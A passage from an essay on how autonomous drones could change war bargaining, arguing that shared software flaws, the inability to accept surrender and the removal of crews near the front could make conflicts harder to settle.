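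Mistakes would be more alike, too. If 1,000 autonomous drones run the same software, one flaw can affect every one of them, whereas 1,000 human pilots will rarely all do badly at once. An enemy that finds the flaw may defeat the whole fleet in a day. Each side's chance of winning then depends on flaws that neither knows much about until the fighting starts. In the bargaining example, this could easily raise the disagreement from 0.10 to 0.20, and even costs of 0.09 on each side would then be too low to leave room for a deal.

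Soldiers would have less chance to surrender. Ruslan Anitin survived near Bakhmut because a drone's operators saw him plead and decided to spare him. Unless an autonomous weapon can recognise a surrender and has instructions to accept it, soldiers facing it have no reason to stop fighting except to flee.

Drone operators are also still within the enemy's reach. Ukrainian marines recently used a flying drone to carry an explosive robot across the Dnipro river, where it destroyed a position from which Russians were flying drones (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro*). As long as crews must work near the front, each army can kill the other's people on the battlefield, and Gartzke's reason for expecting attacks on civilians does not fully apply. Weapons that need no crew nearby would remove those targets on both sides.
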